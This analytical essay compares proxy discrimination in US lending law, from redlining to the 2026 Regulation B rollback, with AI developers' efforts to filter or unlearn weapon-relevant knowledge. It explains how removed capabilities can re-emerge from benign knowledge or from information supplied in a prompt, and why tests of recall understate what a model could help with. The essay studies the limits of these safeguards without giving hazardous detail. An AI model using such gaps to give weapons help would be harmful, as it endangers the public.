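# Proxy discrimination and the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI models

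## What does a race-blind lender share with an AI model stripped of dangerous knowledge?

Proxy discrimination is the use of a permitted factor as a stand-in for a forbidden one. For example, a bank that is barred from considering race can reach many of the same decisions by looking at where applicants live. Courts and regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar one when they try to remove dangerous capabilities from their models, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, while keeping the general biology and chemistry that make the models useful. How much the removal helps depends on what the model can still do with the knowledge that remains.

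A lender may say that its credit model never sees race, and an AI developer may say that nobody taught its model about weapons. Both claims may be true, but the loan decisions might still follow race, and the AI model might still be able to help with a weapon. Sharma (2026), writing from inside the US lender Upstart, reports in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that firms typically try to avoid direct discrimination by building models without the protected attributes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described removing potentially harmful information from training data on its Alignment Science Blog. It found the information with a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, and then trained new models from scratch on the remaining data.

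### The shared form

Let S stand for the forbidden thing, P for the related things that stay, and T for the outcome that the system still pursues.

| | Lender | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| S (taken out) | Race | Knowledge specific to making a weapon |
| P (kept) | Postcode, surname, occupation | General biology, chemistry, programming |
| T (pursued) | Predicting who will repay | Giving a useful answer to whatever a user asks |

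The problem arises only if P carries information about S and S is useful for T. If postcodes carried no information about race, removing race from the file would solve the problem. Approximating race also wouldn't improve the lender's model if race didn't help predict repayment. Both conditions often hold in lending, because wealth, credit history and place of residence differ by race.

The two cases differ most in T. A lender chooses one T and scores every applicant on it, so a proxy can affect every decision without anyone intending it. A general-purpose AI model gets a new T with every request, and S is irrelevant to most requests but essential to a few. Training on filtered text also gives a model no particular reward for rebuilding S, whereas training on the lender's own records directly rewards finding a good proxy for race. The AI version of the problem therefore depends much more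 on someone making a request that requires S.

Hardly anyone seems to have compared the two fields in print. The nearest thing is a footnote in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a paper on law and AI by Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024). It observes that fairness researchers already separate a model that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from what a magistrate does with the scores, but it doesn't discuss proxies. One of the co-authors, Solon Barocas, had earlier written with Andrew Selbst on proxies in discrimination law, so the paper could have made the connection. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024), a paper on fairness, argues that nobody can keep a language model unaware of sensitive traits, because such traits run all through the text it trains on. It covers demographic traits, not dangerous capabilities. The rest of the comparison is this text's own analogy,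 which no court or regulator has adopted.

### What the two systems learn

A predictive model is a formula fitted to past cases. A lender lists, for each past loan, what it knew when the borrower applied (income, occupation, length of credit history) and how the loan ended. A fitting procedure adjusts the weight on each item until the formula's predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The lender then applies the formula to new applicants. Any item that improves the match, for whatever reason, can receive weight.

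*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a hypothetical bank that trains an AI system on twenty years of loans, with no data on skin colour. The system learns that people from postal code F-67075 often defaulted, and it uses the code to predict default. If the code correlates with racial origin, the bank will end up refusing loans to people of that origin. Barocas and Selbst call the cause redundant encoding, meaning that other data also contain information about membership of a protected group. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, quoted in *Private Again* (2026), expect a sophisticated model to use any data that even partly stands in for the missing trait. *Private Again* adds that the model needs proxies to do this, so a seller who deals only with a buyer's AI agent, and receives no location or shopping history, has nothing from which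 to build a substitute.

A language model is also a predictive model, but it predicts text. Training compares the model's prediction of the next word in a passage with the actual word, then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to improve similar predictions. It repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Predicting the next word in a chemistry textbook well requires a fair amount of chemistry, so the parameters come to hold knowledge as well as grammar.

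Bogen and colleagues stress that an AI model, unlike a database, does not store dangerous knowledge in rows that someone could delete. They distinguish observed information, which appears in a particular training document, from latent information, which is a pattern the model learns from many documents, none of which needs to state it. Their example is a high-school chemistry curriculum, from which a person can derive the formulas of toxic molecules. A developer can search for a document that prints such a formula, but has no comparable way to search for everything from which the formula could be derived, short of excluding school chemistry altogether.

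Knowing a fact is also different from being able to carry out a task. Many people know that yeast makes bread rise but could not bake a loaf. As Bogen and colleagues point out, a formula is not enough to produce a molecule, and success depends partly on what the user already knows. Conversely, a model that lacks a fact may still complete the task if a user includes the fact in the prompt.

Common tests tend to measure what a model knows more than what it can do. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a standard test for this work, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Its creators call it a "proxy measurement" of hazardous knowledge, meaning a safer substitute for a dangerous test, not a proxy in the legal sense. Bogen and colleagues object that multiple-choice questions don't allow open-ended reasoning over user-supplied material. A low score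 is decent evidence that a model cannot recall certain facts, but weaker evidence about what it could help somebody do.

### Terms from discrimination law

A protected trait is a characteristic that the law bars or restricts as a basis for decisions, such as religion in hiring. The list varies by statute. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* lists sex and marital status as original grounds in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, the main US law on discrimination in lending, and race, age and national origin as later additions.

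A proxy is a factor that can stand in for a forbidden one. A landlord who turns away everyone with a certain kind of surname can discriminate by ethnicity without asking about it. Several harmless-looking factors can also act as a proxy in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of browsing history, which can reveal gender. Some proxies are stronger than others, and Sharma uses the term "proxy capacity" for the extent to which someone could recreate the protected attribute from a given feature. Fairness through unawareness means leaving the trait out of the inputs and treating the result as fair. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* calls this approach ineffective because of redundant encoding, which means that other features can still reveal the trait.

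Disparate treatment, or direct discrimination in Europe, means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when a manager rejects a candidate for being a woman. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination in Europe, arises when a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others without adequate justification. A minimum height for a desk job would be a clear example, because it excludes more women than men and the work does not require it.

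Proxies are hard to place in either category. Sharma counts decisions based on proxies as disparate treatment, while *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes disparate treatment as intentional discrimination. It is not obvious whose intention is involved when a fitting procedure selects postcode as a predictor.

The distinction matters more in American lending than it did a year ago. *Consumer Laws and Regulations*, an older manual from the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), listed both doctrines as principal theories of liability under the credit act. On April 22, 2026, the Bureau reversed itself. According to a notice on its page for the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, a new rule removes the "effects test" and states that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule's effective date was July 21, according to *CFPB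 Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a bulletin from the law firm Husch Blackwell. It remains unlawful for a lender to intentionally use neutral criteria as proxies, according to the National Consumer Law Center's critical analysis, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to restore the old protections, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Rouzer wrote the report for the NCLC, which is helping to represent the plaintiffs.

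### Terms from work on AI capabilities

Dual-use knowledge has both beneficial and harmful uses. Knowing how a lock works helps both locksmiths and burglars. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of virology, which vaccine developers need but which could also help someone make a pathogen.

Data filtering removes selected material from the training data before a model learns from it. Unlearning alters an already trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for unlearning: the altered model should neither show nor retain the knowledge, and its performance on unrelated tasks should not change. The paper also warns that even after a successful removal, a model may regain what it lost by recombining benign knowledge.

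Suppression stops a model from showing a capability but leaves what supports that capability in place. A pharmacist who declines to tell a customer the lethal dose of a drug still knows it. The research group EleutherAI, in a blog post with the same title as its paper *Deep Ignorance*, classifies the best-known safeguards as suppression: training models to refuse and filtering what users type. Many papers use "unlearning" for suppression as well as removal, and Siddiqui and colleagues cite evidence that even methods meant to remove knowledge can leave traces from which it re-emerges.

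A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A railway operator might present one before it opens a new line. An AI developer might use one to argue that a model is acceptable to release because it cannot give serious help with a weapon. That claim is about the model's abilities, but the developer's best evidence may concern only the training data.

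### Three meanings of "removed"

Much confusion comes from using one word for three different achievements.

Input removal means that nobody gives S to the system. The lender's file has no column for race, and the developer's training data contain no documents on weapons. This is the easiest achievement to check, since an auditor can inspect the file or the data. However, a filter applied to a vast collection of text will miss some documents.

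Information removal means that nobody can recover S from what is left. For the lender, this can be stated exactly as Pr(S | P) = Pr(S), which means that reading everything else in the file doesn't change the probability that an applicant belongs to a given group. For the developer, it means that the model's parameters contain neither the dangerous facts nor enough material to work them out. The postcode and chemistry curriculum examples are both cases of input removal without information removal.

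Ability removal means that the system can no longer do what S made possible. The lender's model cannot sort applicants by race, even roughly, and the AI model cannot give meaningful help with the dangerous task, however someone phrases the request and whatever material they supply. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described a similar ideal for unlearning, in which the model cannot show the behaviour even when someone tries to extract the knowledge, in unfamiliar situations such as foreign languages, or after small amounts of further training. It added that existing methods often fell short.

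For the lender, removing information is enough to remove the ability. If everything in the file, taken together, is independent of race, then any score computed from the file alone has the same distribution for every race. The same inference fails for a language model because users can put the information back in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text on dual-use biology out of the training data. The resulting models lacked the knowledge when tested, but could still use it when it appeared in the prompt. The University of Oxford announced the research under the headline *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*. That headline is about ability, while the good test results concerned information.

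The weaker achievements still have value. Someone who has to work out which facts are missing and find them elsewhere faces a harder job than someone who can simply ask the model. *Critique of machine unlearning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses more confidence in unlearning concrete facts than in unlearning capabilities, which seems right. A tester can name a fact and ask for it, but an ability appears only when somebody finds a way to draw it out, so failed attempts are evidence of absence only to the extent that the testers were skilled and persistent. Siddiqui and colleagues regard certifying that a capability is absent, rather than merely not appearing, as an unsolved problem.

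## What was redlining, and why did the law begin to look at effects?

Redlining was the practice of refusing or restricting credit across a whole neighbourhood, regardless of the applicant's finances. In twentieth-century American cities, the affected neighbourhoods were disproportionately Black. Lenders gave financial risk as their reason. Redlining is the standard example of an address serving as a proxy for race, and it helps explain why American courts came to examine a rule's effects as well as its wording.

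### How redlining worked

A mortgage lender takes the risk that the borrower may stop paying and that the house may then sell for less than the debt. The second risk depends partly on the neighbourhood, so lenders have always had an ordinary reason to care where a house stands. In the 1930s the federal government entered the mortgage market on a large scale and began to assess neighbourhoods itself. The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) notes that most accounts trace the federal role in redlining to two agencies of that decade.

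The first was the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), which took over mortgages from struggling banks. By 1936 it had bought a tenth of all non-farm mortgages in the country, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021). HOLC also produced colour-coded maps of American cities that graded each neighbourhood for lending risk, from A (green) to D (red). Krimmel (2017) studied 51 cities that held about 46% of the urban population. In 1940 the average D area had a higher share of Black residents, fewer homeowners and lower house values than the average C area. Because the D areas were also poorer, it is hard to tell how much the graders were responding to race and how much to poverty.

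The second agency, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), insured private mortgages against default. Lenders had much less reason to lend where the FHA refused to insure. In its underwriting manual, the FHA told valuers to treat racial mixing in a neighbourhood as a threat to property values. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, found that the FHA did not insure mortgages in the low-income urban neighbourhoods where the vast majority of urban Black Americans lived. The agency evaluated neighbourhoods using block-level data from the census and New Deal relief programmes.

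Private lenders redlined too, and other practices had similar effects. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes zoning rules that kept out cheaper, denser housing, and covenants in which owners promised not to sell or rent to anyone who wasn't white. The Supreme Court stopped courts from enforcing such covenants in 1948. An audit of rejected mortgage applications would have missed people who were deterred from applying. The chapter quotes the historian Richard Rothstein on Black veterans of the Second World War, many of whom never applied for government-backed mortgages because they knew the Veterans Administration would turn them down.

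Much of this discrimination was open. The FHA's valuers didn't need a proxy because they could consider the race of a neighbourhood's residents and say so. The proxy problem came later, when the paperwork no longer mentioned race but still recorded the neighbourhood, which could stand in for race.

### How much did the maps themselves cause?

The HOLC maps are the most famous artefact of redlining, and economic historians disagree about how much harm they did. In *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder argue that they did a good deal. They compare neighbourhoods on either side of the lines, and they use propensity scores to match places that were about equally likely to end up on the worse side. They conclude that the maps reduced homeownership, house values and rents in later decades and increased racial segregation. In *Long Term Effects of the 1930s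 HOLC Redlining Maps*, a summary of their research on 149 cities, they roughly estimate that redlining could account for 40 to 50% of the gap in house values they studied.

Such comparisons can mislead because the mapmakers didn't draw their lines at random. If a line followed an existing divide between a richer and a poorer area, the two sides would have differed later even without a map. Krimmel's design partly addresses this by comparing changes over time in D areas with those in adjacent C areas, which removes any fixed difference between them. It doesn't correct for trends that were already diverging before the map was drawn.

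Aaronson and colleagues have a second test that doesn't rely on the lines. HOLC drew maps only for cities above a certain population, so the test compares cities just above the cut-off with cities just below it. The results are broadly similar to those of the first test.

Fishback and colleagues look at the lending instead, and find that HOLC lent widely to Black homeowners and in the neighbourhoods its maps rated poorly. The FHA's pattern of exclusion predated the maps and hardly changed after they were made. Fishback and colleagues conclude that the maps had little effect on where either agency did business, and that the FHA had already developed its own way of redlining. Related work summarised by NBER finds that Black households were concentrated in distressed parts of northern cities years before the maps, and that the maps locked in this pattern but did not create it. *HOLC Maps*, the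 published version of that work, argues that the studies of long-run effects should first have examined systematically how HOLC made the maps.

The two sides partly measure different things. Fishback and colleagues look at federal mortgage activity in the 1930s, and Aaronson and colleagues look at neighbourhoods decades later. Both findings could be true if private lenders used the maps, or if the HOLC lines happened to run close to boundaries that the FHA drew by its own methods. In the second case, a study of HOLC lines would pick up harm that the FHA caused. But that doesn't easily explain the result at the population cut-off, because the FHA presumably operated on both sides of it. The FHA's refusals probably did more harm than the maps, though the cut-off result makes it hard to conclude that the maps did none.

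Which agency was more to blame matters little for the law, because under either account lenders and insurers sorted people by neighbourhood, and the sorting closely followed race.

### What Congress forbade, and what an address still revealed

Congress passed the Fair Housing Act in 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. The act forbids discrimination in selling, renting, advertising and financing homes, and originally covered race, colour, religion and national origin. Its financing rules apply to loans for buying, building, improving, repairing or maintaining a home. The act also covers indirect methods. According to *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, an advertiser can break it by targeting housing ads at areas in a way that correlates with race.

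The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 did the same for credit in general, though it didn't cover race until later. Congress passed it partly because lenders made women reapply for credit when they married, usually in the husband's name.

These acts barred lenders from refusing borrowers for being Black, but lenders could still ask for an address and had good reason to. Decades of segregation had linked addresses to race, and also to wealth, because families shut out of homeownership had no gains in home value to pass on to their children. An address could therefore help predict repayment and still reflect the effects of the old discrimination.

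A lender that decides by neighbourhood can refuse most Black applicants without knowing anyone's race. Suppose it receives 100 applications from the north of a city, 80 from Black applicants and 20 from white applicants, and 100 from the south, 10 from Black applicants and 90 from white applicants. If it refuses everyone from the north and accepts everyone from the south, it refuses 80 of the 90 Black applicants (89%) and 20 of the 110 white applicants (18%).

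According to Rouzer, the homeownership gap between Black and white Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960. Lending is only one cause of the gap, so the figure doesn't measure how well the two acts worked, but it does show how much a person's address can still reflect this history.

### *Griggs* and the three-step test

The idea that a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its effects came from a case about jobs. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination. Duke Power, a utility in North Carolina, had previously kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. On the day Title VII took effect, the company introduced aptitude tests. It also required a high-school diploma for its better departments. Both requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones.

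In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding that it had meant to discriminate. Employees without the required diploma or test scores were already doing the better jobs satisfactorily, so the requirements had little to do with the work. The Court also pointed out that unequal schooling could explain the gap in test scores, so a requirement that looked the same for everyone was passing on a disadvantage from school.

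Later cases turned this into a sequence in which the burden of proof changes hands, and Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* sets out the steps:

1. The worker who sues identifies a specific practice and shows that it selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
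3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer's aims with less discriminatory effect.

A disparity alone is therefore not a violation. If a delivery firm requires a driving licence and so hires fewer people from some group, it easily passes the second step. It loses at the third only if a less exclusionary alternative would work as well.

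Predictive models cause problems at all three steps. At the first, the worker must name the practice that causes the disparity, which is harder to do for a model that combines hundreds of inputs than for a written test. At the second, an employer can defend a selection method with data showing that it correlates with job performance. Barocas and Selbst, whose work the chapter discusses, consider this a very low bar for machine learning, because the technique is designed to find correlations with a target. The legal scholar Pauline Kim replies that the text of Title VII could cover discriminatory models, although the doctrine courts have built on it fits them poorly.

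The third step may be the most useful for models, because a developer can often train several versions and compare their accuracy and their effects on each group. But the person who has to propose the alternative is usually an outsider with no access to the model or the data.

### The four-fifths rule

How large must a disparity be? In 1978 a group of agencies led by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued guidelines for employers. They compare selection rates as a ratio:

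selection rate of the less-selected group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is a warning sign. Suppose an employer hires 60 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 50 Black applicants. The hiring rates are 60% and 40%, and 40 ÷ 60 is about 0.67, which is below 0.8. The employer would have had to hire at least 24 of the 50 Black applicants to reach 0.8.

The rule is a guideline and courts needn't follow it. A few more invented cases show why they shouldn't follow it mechanically.

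| Case | Higher rate | Lower rate | Ratio | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny employer | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0.67 | One more hire would make the rates equal |
| Huge employer | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,800 of 10,000 (48%) | 0.96 | Passes, but chance would produce so large a gap only about once in 200 times |
| Generous lender | 98% approved | 95% approved | 0.97 | Passes, but one group's refusal rate is 2.5 times the other's |

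The first two cases explain why the guidelines also consider statistical significance, or how unlikely the gap would be by chance alone. Significance seems wrong as the only test, because with enough applicants even a trivial difference becomes significant. Some commentators would nonetheless rely on it alone now that employers have so much data. The lender's case raises a different problem, because the ratio depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals, and there is no mathematical reason to choose one over the other.

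### From *Inclusive Communities* to a defence for algorithms

In housing, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted a rule on discriminatory effects in 2013, with its own shifting burdens of proof. Two years later, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, the Supreme Court confirmed that claims under the Fair Housing Act can be based on discriminatory effects. The case was again about location, as a non-profit group argued that Texas had steered tax credits for low-income housing towards Black inner-city areas and away from white suburbs.

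The Court held that people can sue over disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, but that a statistical gap alone isn't enough. The person suing must show what the Court called "robust causality" between the defendant's policy and the gap. The Court also said that the act was not a tool for forcing housing authorities to reorder their priorities.

HUD then set out to rewrite its rule to match the decision, and in August 2019 it proposed a special defence for models. Xiang's *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* calls it a safe harbour and the closest any federal body had come to defining algorithmic bias. Under the proposal, a defendant could defeat a claim at the first step by listing the material factors that went into the model, showing that none of them relied in any material part on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected classes, and showing that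 the model predicted credit risk or some other valid objective.

This would have made removing the protected trait and its most obvious proxies from a model's inputs a complete defense to a claim about effects. Xiang reports that machine-learning researchers widely consider this approach naive. Examining factors one at a time misses proxies that work only in combination. The second condition added little protection. Xiang calls it trivial because HUD set no minimum accuracy, so almost any model a lender would want to use could meet it.

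The defence also gave lenders no reason to measure outcomes, since it required only a list of inputs. A lender whose model refused 89% of Black applicants could have won at the first step, before anyone asked whether the refusals were justified. An AI developer who presents a filtered training set as proof of safety is asking for a similar defence, though no court has drawn this analogy.

HUD received about 45,758 comments on the whole proposal. In September 2020 it dropped the language on algorithms from the final rule, saying it was premature to address algorithms more directly. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the final rule before it took effect, and in 2023 HUD reinstated the 2013 version.

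### The law in December 2026

Federal policy turned against effects liability on April 23, 2025, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order makes it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", and directs agencies to review their rules and consider repealing or amending them. It cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so its effect varies by area of law.

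| Area | Basis of effects liability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | *Griggs*, then Congress in 1991 | Still in the statute, though federal policy is to avoid using it |
| Housing | HUD's rule of 2013, *Inclusive Communities* in 2015 | Still available in court; HUD has proposed deleting its rule |
| Credit | Regulation B, from 1977 | Gone from the regulation since July 21, 2026; lawsuits under way |
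| Programmes with federal funding | Agency rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Four departments have dropped their rules; HUD has proposed to |

In housing, HUD first gave enforcement priority to claims of intentional discrimination in a September 2025 memorandum, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. In January 2026, it proposed to delete its effects rule and leave the matter to the courts. One reason HUD (2026) gave was that the rule carried little weight because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute. It also maintained that deleting the rule would not affect anyone's rights.

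Opposition came from some unexpected groups, including the National Association of Realtors, which told HUD that disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act is settled law and that the department should keep using it to protect property rights (NAR, 2026). HUD appears not to have issued a final rule by early December. A final rule would leave *Inclusive Communities* in place, but people bringing claims would lose a written standard and, in practice, a federal agency willing to press their case.

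The change in credit goes further. Husch Blackwell reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted its new version of Regulation B as proposed, despite roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The new rule denies that Congress intended an effects test, reversing wording that dated from 1977. The Bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

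It is unclear whether judges will accept the Bureau's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act covers disparate impact, and the absence of deference weakens the Bureau's position just as it weakened the case for HUD's old rule. The National Urban League and its co-plaintiff sued in October, after an earlier challenge by other plaintiffs. Those plaintiffs include businesses, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), which also mentions services that help lenders find and reduce bias in machine-learning credit models. The October case is before the same Massachusetts district court that blocked HUD's rule in 2020.

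Effects rules had the weakest legal basis where they applied to organisations that receive federal money. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court said that Title VI itself forbids only intentional discrimination, and that private plaintiffs could not sue to enforce the agencies' broader rules. The Justice Department removed its effects provisions in December 2025. The Transportation Department did the same in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department also removed its provisions in a 2026 rule, which KFF analyses in *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). In August, HUD proposed the same change for its own grant recipients, with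 comments due by October 9.

State law is largely untouched. Many states have their own discrimination statutes, and California's, for example, covers housing practices with a discriminatory effect regardless of intent. HUD says that its January proposal does not override state law, but the California Civil Rights Department (2026) still opposed it. On September 17, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying that they would keep enforcing federal and state protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026). A national lender may therefore still need to measure its model's effects, though this now depends more on where its customers live.

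### For and against judging effects

One argument for judging effects is that they can be evidence of intent. People who discriminate deliberately rarely admit it, so a large, unexplained disparity may be the only visible sign. Duke Power's timing illustrates this. The argument is stronger for models, because a developer who wants to discriminate can choose from many proxies and leave no record of the reason.

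A second argument is that when past injustice has left one group with worse schools or less wealth, a careless rule can extend the injustice even if no one intends it. Ordinary lawsuits don't reach such cases. If a grandchild of one of Rothstein's veterans inherited nothing because the government kept the family out of homeownership, the grandchild has no particular official or lender to sue. Effects liability makes today's employers and lenders responsible for some of the repair, but only when they cannot justify the rule or when a fairer one would work as well.

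HUD (2026), the August notice, is the fullest recent statement of the case against the effects test, and it makes three objections. The first is that an agency has no authority to use rules under Title VI to forbid what Title VI permits. Given *Sandoval*, this is a serious objection under Title VI, but it doesn't apply to employment, where Congress itself enacted the effects test.

The second objection is constitutional. An organisation that fears liability has to find out how its decisions affect each race, and the easiest way to avoid trouble is then to adjust the results by race. That would be intentional discrimination, which the law also forbids. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, for example, the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, threw out a promotion exam because Black candidates had passed at a lower rate. White and Hispanic firefighters who would have qualified sued, and the Supreme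 Court agreed that the city had discriminated against them. Kim reads the case narrowly, because those candidates had already spent time and money preparing for the exam. In her view, an employer that improves its selection method before anyone applies is in a different position. A lender that picks the fairer of two equally accurate models before using either seems closer to that employer's position than to New Haven's.

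HUD's third objection is cost and confusion. The notice repeats the executive order's complaint that fear of lawsuits has kept businesses from hiring on merit. The order also refers to a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" whenever outcomes differ. That claim is hard to reconcile with the three steps, in which a difference in outcomes only begins the case, or with the results of litigation. The legal scholar Katie Eyer, quoted in *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, reports that of every 100 discrimination plaintiffs who litigate to a conclusion, only 4 win any relief. Her figure covers discrimination claims of every kind and leaves out settlements, so it can't show how often employers give in, or change a sound hiring test, to avoid being sued.

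The legal arguments rest on a disagreement about what discrimination law is for. Xiang describes two principles. Anti-classification holds that the law should prevent people from being treated differently by race, which makes a decision-maker's blindness to race look like a virtue. Anti-subordination holds that the law should break down hierarchies between groups, even if that requires some attention to race. Someone who accepts only the first principle can still value data on effects as a clue to hidden discriminatory intent, but will not object to a disparity if no such intent lies behind it.

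On either view, the practical case for measuring the effects of predictive models seems strong. A model can use a proxy that nobody chose, so there may be no intention to discover and nothing suspicious in the list of inputs. But measuring outcomes requires knowing who belongs to which group. Xiang notes that fear of liability has discouraged companies from using this information, leaving some unable to check whether their race-blind models are fair.

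## When does the law treat a neutral factor as the forbidden one?

Someone harmed by a neutral rule can challenge its effects as disparate impact, or argue that the neutral factor is really a stand-in for the forbidden one, which would make the rule disparate treatment. The second argument is harder to win but leaves the defendant fewer defenses, because a good enough business reason can often justify disparate impact but rarely excuses disparate treatment. The second argument also matters more in American lending now that the federal credit regulation has dropped its effects test.

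American courts have no settled definition of a proxy. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that judges have accepted ancestry and location as proxies for race, but not pending criminal charges or hairstyles heavily associated with race. It attributes this to judges' intuitions about what race is. Part of the explanation is probably that judges in different cases have applied different tests.

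### Evasion: the grandfather clause

In 1910 Oklahoma began requiring voters to pass a literacy test. It exempted anyone who had been entitled to vote on or before January 1, 1866, anyone who had lived in a foreign country at that time, and their descendants. Almost no Black Southerners could vote in 1866, four years before the Fifteenth Amendment forbade denying the vote because of race. The exemption therefore covered most white Oklahomans but very few Black Oklahomans.

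The Supreme Court struck down the exemption in *Guinn v. United States* (1915). The clause didn't mention race, but the Court could find no reason for choosing a date before the Fifteenth Amendment except to restore what the amendment had abolished. The date didn't track race perfectly, since a few northern states had let Black men vote before 1866 and the descendants of those men would have been exempt. The clause was still unlawful because the date had no legitimate purpose.

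Oklahoma tried again in 1916 with a law that automatically kept the vote for everyone who had voted in 1914, when the grandfather clause was still in force. Other qualified citizens had twelve days to register, with a short extension for people who were ill or away, and anyone who missed the deadline lost the vote for good. A Black citizen named Lane tried to register in 1934 and sued when officials refused. In *Lane v. Wilson* (1939), the Supreme Court ruled for him, saying that the Fifteenth Amendment reaches "sophisticated as well as simple-minded modes of discrimination".

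In the second scheme, voting in 1914 was a proxy for having qualifying ancestors in 1866, which was itself a proxy for race. Striking down the first rule had not been enough, because the list of 1914 voters preserved its results and the state could base a new rule on that list.

This reasoning works best when a factor has no plausible purpose other than to pick out the group. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) quotes the best-known modern example, from *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993): "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews." But the Court went on to hold that opposing abortion is not the same as hostility to women, since people oppose abortion for other reasons. A lender can defend its use of postcodes in the same way, because location affects what a house is worth.

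### Intent: "because of" or "in spite of"

In 1971 Helen Feeney, a Massachusetts state employee, got the second-highest score on a civil-service exam, but the state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans, and a veteran with a lower score got the job. Massachusetts law put every veteran who passed an exam ahead of every non-veteran. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, partly because a federal quota had for many years limited women to 2% of the armed forces.

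The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979). The law predictably kept women out of the better jobs, but the Court held that foreseeing a result is different from intending it. To prove discriminatory purpose, Feeney had to show that the legislature acted at least partly "because of" the effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. The Court also noted that the preference disadvantaged many men who had never served. In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that when the effect on women is this severe and predictable, the state should have to prove that sex played no part.

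*Feeney* is a difficult precedent for anyone challenging a predictive model. If a fitting procedure gives weight to postcode because postcode predicts default, nobody at the bank chose it because of its effect on Black applicants. The case is harder if the bank later discovers the effect and keeps the variable. On a strict reading of *Feeney*, the bank has kept it in spite of the effect and is safe from this kind of claim. Fagan thinks that keeping the variable after discovering the effect strengthens an inference of intent, at least when the variable is a nearly perfect substitute for the protected trait. That seems a reasonable view of the evidence, although it is somewhat closer to Marshall's position.

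### Correlation: pensions and age

In 1986 the Hazen Paper Company fired Walter Biggins, aged 62, a few weeks before he would have completed the ten years of service needed to make his pension rights permanent. Older workers tend to have more years of service, so Biggins argued that firing him over his pension amounted to firing him for his age.

In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993) the Supreme Court disagreed. A worker in her thirties may have ten years of service, and one in his sixties may have joined last month, so an employer can consider service while ignoring age. (Firing someone to avoid paying a pension breaks a different federal law.) But the Court added that an employer that targets workers close to a pension because it assumes they are old is using pension status as a proxy for age, and may be liable for age discrimination. The same factor can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending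 on why the employer used it.

The first half of this ruling, if read broadly, would allow every proxy, because a proxy is always a different thing from the trait it stands in for. The second half is more useful against human managers than against models, because managers have assumptions. A model may give weight to years of service only because service tracks age, even if nobody at the company made the assumption that the Court described. *Hazen Paper* does not settle whether that counts as age discrimination.

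### Closeness of fit

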